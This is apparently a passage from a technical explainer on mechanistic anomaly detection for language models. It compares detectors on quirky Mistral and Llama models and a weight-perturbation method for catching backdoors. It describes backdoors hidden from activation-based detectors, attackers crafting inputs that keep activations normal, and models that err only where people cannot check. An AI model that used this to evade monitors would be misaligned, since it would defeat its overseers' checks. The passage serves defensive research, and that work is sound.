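A detector could also succeed by noticing a new name rather than responding to the faulty rule, because its trusted data never contained the name "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted data used four Alice-like names and the test data used twelve others, so every name in the test was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector got worse or failed to improve on every dataset except one.

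Johnston and colleagues tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives their average AUROC for each dataset. The first five datasets are arithmetic tasks.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
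| City population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Contradiction between sentences | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Some scores were low because Llama had not properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, sentence contradictions or science questions, which left little to detect. The science questions were also severely imbalanced, with "true" the answer to nearly all the easy ones and "false" the answer to nearly all the hard ones. But detection was also close to chance for city population and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rules.

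The high scores may also be misleading. On modular addition, the detectors separated the two groups of prompts well even though Mistral largely failed to learn Bob's rule. The detectors were presumably responding to some other difference, perhaps between the two groups of names.

The research group EleutherAI, where much of this work took place, found that the results depended mostly on how far Bob's activations moved from Alice's. The measure was the squared distance between the two means divided by the total variance:

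$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. A developer cannot use $S$ to predict whether a detector will work, because computing it requires examples of the anomaly.

### More flexible density models

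A Gaussian describes activations only crudely, so a better density model might help. EleutherAI tried a normalising flow (the kind of invertible network discussed earlier for images) and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents an activation as a combination of a few features out of many. The table gives average AUROCs from Johnston and colleagues. All these detectors used only trusted data.

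| Input to the detector | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of removing parts of the model | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Output of the flow | Density under the flow | not tested | 0.581 |
| Output of the flow | Mahalanobis distance | not tested | 0.737 |
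| SAE features | Mahalanobis distance, no correlations | not tested | 0.729 |
| SAE features | Number of features never active in trusted data | not tested | 0.737 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. It did slightly better than the Gaussian on both models, but neither the flow nor the SAE improved on plain Mahalanobis distance.

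The flow's own density did worst. EleutherAI had trained the flow on activations from Llama before the quirky fine-tuning, and either the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts probably shifted the activations away from the flow's training data. Fitting a new Gaussian to the flow's outputs raised the score to almost exactly that of the raw activations. EleutherAI found this surprising, since the flow should change the distribution a great deal. The flow may have been close to linear over these activations, which would explain the matching scores because an invertible linear transformation doesn't change Mahalanobis distance.

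Most of these detectors also made the same mistakes. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the SAE feature count, so combining them would add little. The correlation was only 0.60 for detectors that estimate how much removing parts of the model would change the answer. Those detectors were sometimes slightly better than chance where activations gave no signal, but simply combining the two kinds did not raise the average.

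The simplified relative distance did not work well on quirky models either. Johnston and colleagues tried a version early on and dropped it because it did poorly. Mallen and colleagues found that a modified distance lowered the average AUROC for every kind of probe, for example from 0.94 to 0.90 with logistic regression. They describe the modification as subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix, which is not the formula in Bai and colleagues' paper, so they may have tested a different score.

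EleutherAI also measured distance along only the directions in which Mistral's trusted activations vary most. This lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796, which fits the earlier evidence that low-variance directions matter. After finding no promising results on Llama, EleutherAI gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

### Scoring a whole batch

The largest improvement came from letting the detector use the unlabelled test data as well as the trusted examples. The best method that did this, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. A cluster of anomalies in the test batch will then add extra variance in the direction of that cluster. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction of greatest extra variance.

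On Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance in EleutherAI's results and 0.82 in Johnston and colleagues' later table. On Llama it was 0.79 instead of 0.74.

This gain depends on how common the anomaly is. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch has shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations in one direction, the variance there becomes

$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2$$

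With a shift of 5, the variance is 7.25 if half of the batch is anomalous, which is easy to notice, but only 1.0025 if 1 output in 10,000 is anomalous. It would take about three million outputs for that smaller increase to exceed three standard errors, even if one knew which direction to check. Batch scoring is therefore better suited to reviewing logs that may contain many instances of one problem than to catching the first instance.

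Johnston and colleagues also compared the test data's likelihood under two Gaussians, one fitted to the trusted data and the other to the test data. This is the same approach as using a general language model to stand in for harmful text. The comparison reached 0.83 on Mistral, barely better than the Mahalanobis distance fitted without test data.

### Changing the weights slightly

With any method that relies on activations, an attacker who knows about the detector can also search for inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while keeping the activations close to normal. Keenan and colleagues therefore avoid activations and compare how outputs respond when the model's parameters change.

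Their method starts by making many copies of the model with slightly altered weights. On each copy, it measures the loss on every trusted example. It also measures the loss on the new input, treating the original model's answer as the correct one. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, an alteration that disturbs one should disturb the other, so their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input $x$ with answer $\hat y$ is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

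$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_{\theta}\big(\ell(z_i;\theta),\; \ell(x,\hat y;\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the altered weights and $\ell$ for the loss. Suppose that a trusted example has losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 on four copies. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with it. One with losses of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 has a correlation of zero, which suggests a different mechanism. The detector flags inputs with low average correlations.

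In theory, this should work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. A backdoor has to leave the model's performance on ordinary inputs intact, or routine testing would reveal it. It must therefore depend mostly on weight changes in directions that hardly affect that performance. Altering the weights in those directions changes the backdoor's loss without much changing the losses on trusted inputs.

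Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.98 across several types of language-model backdoor, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. They also have preliminary evidence that the method can detect adversarial images and images from unfamiliar datasets. However, it takes more compute than a Mahalanobis detector, which can reuse activations that the model has already computed. Each new input must be run separately on every altered copy, so 100 copies require 100 runs.

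The theoretical argument covers only mechanisms that are separate from normal behaviour. A model probably writes a guide to breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi using the same knowledge of routers and the same writing skills it uses for ordinary instructions. The guide's loss might then rise and fall with the trusted losses, in which case the detector would not flag it.

### What an alarm means

The quirky models show that an unusual mechanism can still give a correct answer, since Bob's rule is often right. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Bob's rule gives the same answer as Alice and 0.790 where it gives a different one. On Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712. The detector was therefore at least as good at flagging Bob's correct answers as his mistakes. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag such correct answers, because a model that reaches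 the right answer by a bad rule may fail on the next question. But a moderator who treated every alarm as a harmful output would block many correct answers.

Activations also differ for reasons unrelated to a faulty rule. When EleutherAI plotted activations for the city-population questions, one main direction separated Alice's prompts from Bob's, and another separated easy questions from hard ones. Either difference could trigger an alarm. A new topic or a switch to Faroese might also move the activations.

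In a service, these harmless causes would lower precision considerably. Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 comes from an unusual mechanism and a tenth of those outputs are harmful. If a detector catches 90% of the outputs from unusual mechanisms and flags 1% of the rest, 8% of its alarms would be for outputs from an unusual mechanism, and fewer than 1% would be for harmful outputs.

The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret, because the trusted examples define what counts as normal. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that always uses a faulty mechanism that gives wrong answers only on questions people cannot check. The same mechanism would produce both the trusted examples and the later errors, so the errors would not look anomalous. The same problem arises if the trusted set accidentally includes harmful outputs.

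An alarm is therefore more useful for prompting further checks than as a final judgment. A service could send flagged outputs to a guard model or a person, and a developer could set aside flagged examples during training. Johnston and colleagues think the methods may already be good enough for these low-stakes uses, where missing one case does little damage and new examples can improve the detector over time. For high-stakes uses, where the first failure matters, they want better detectors and tests that more closely resemble the intended task. *MAADBench* (2026) provides a more realistic test, with 17,180 labelled actions by multi-agent AI systems, but about 20% of those actions are anomalous, probably a much higher share than most services would see.
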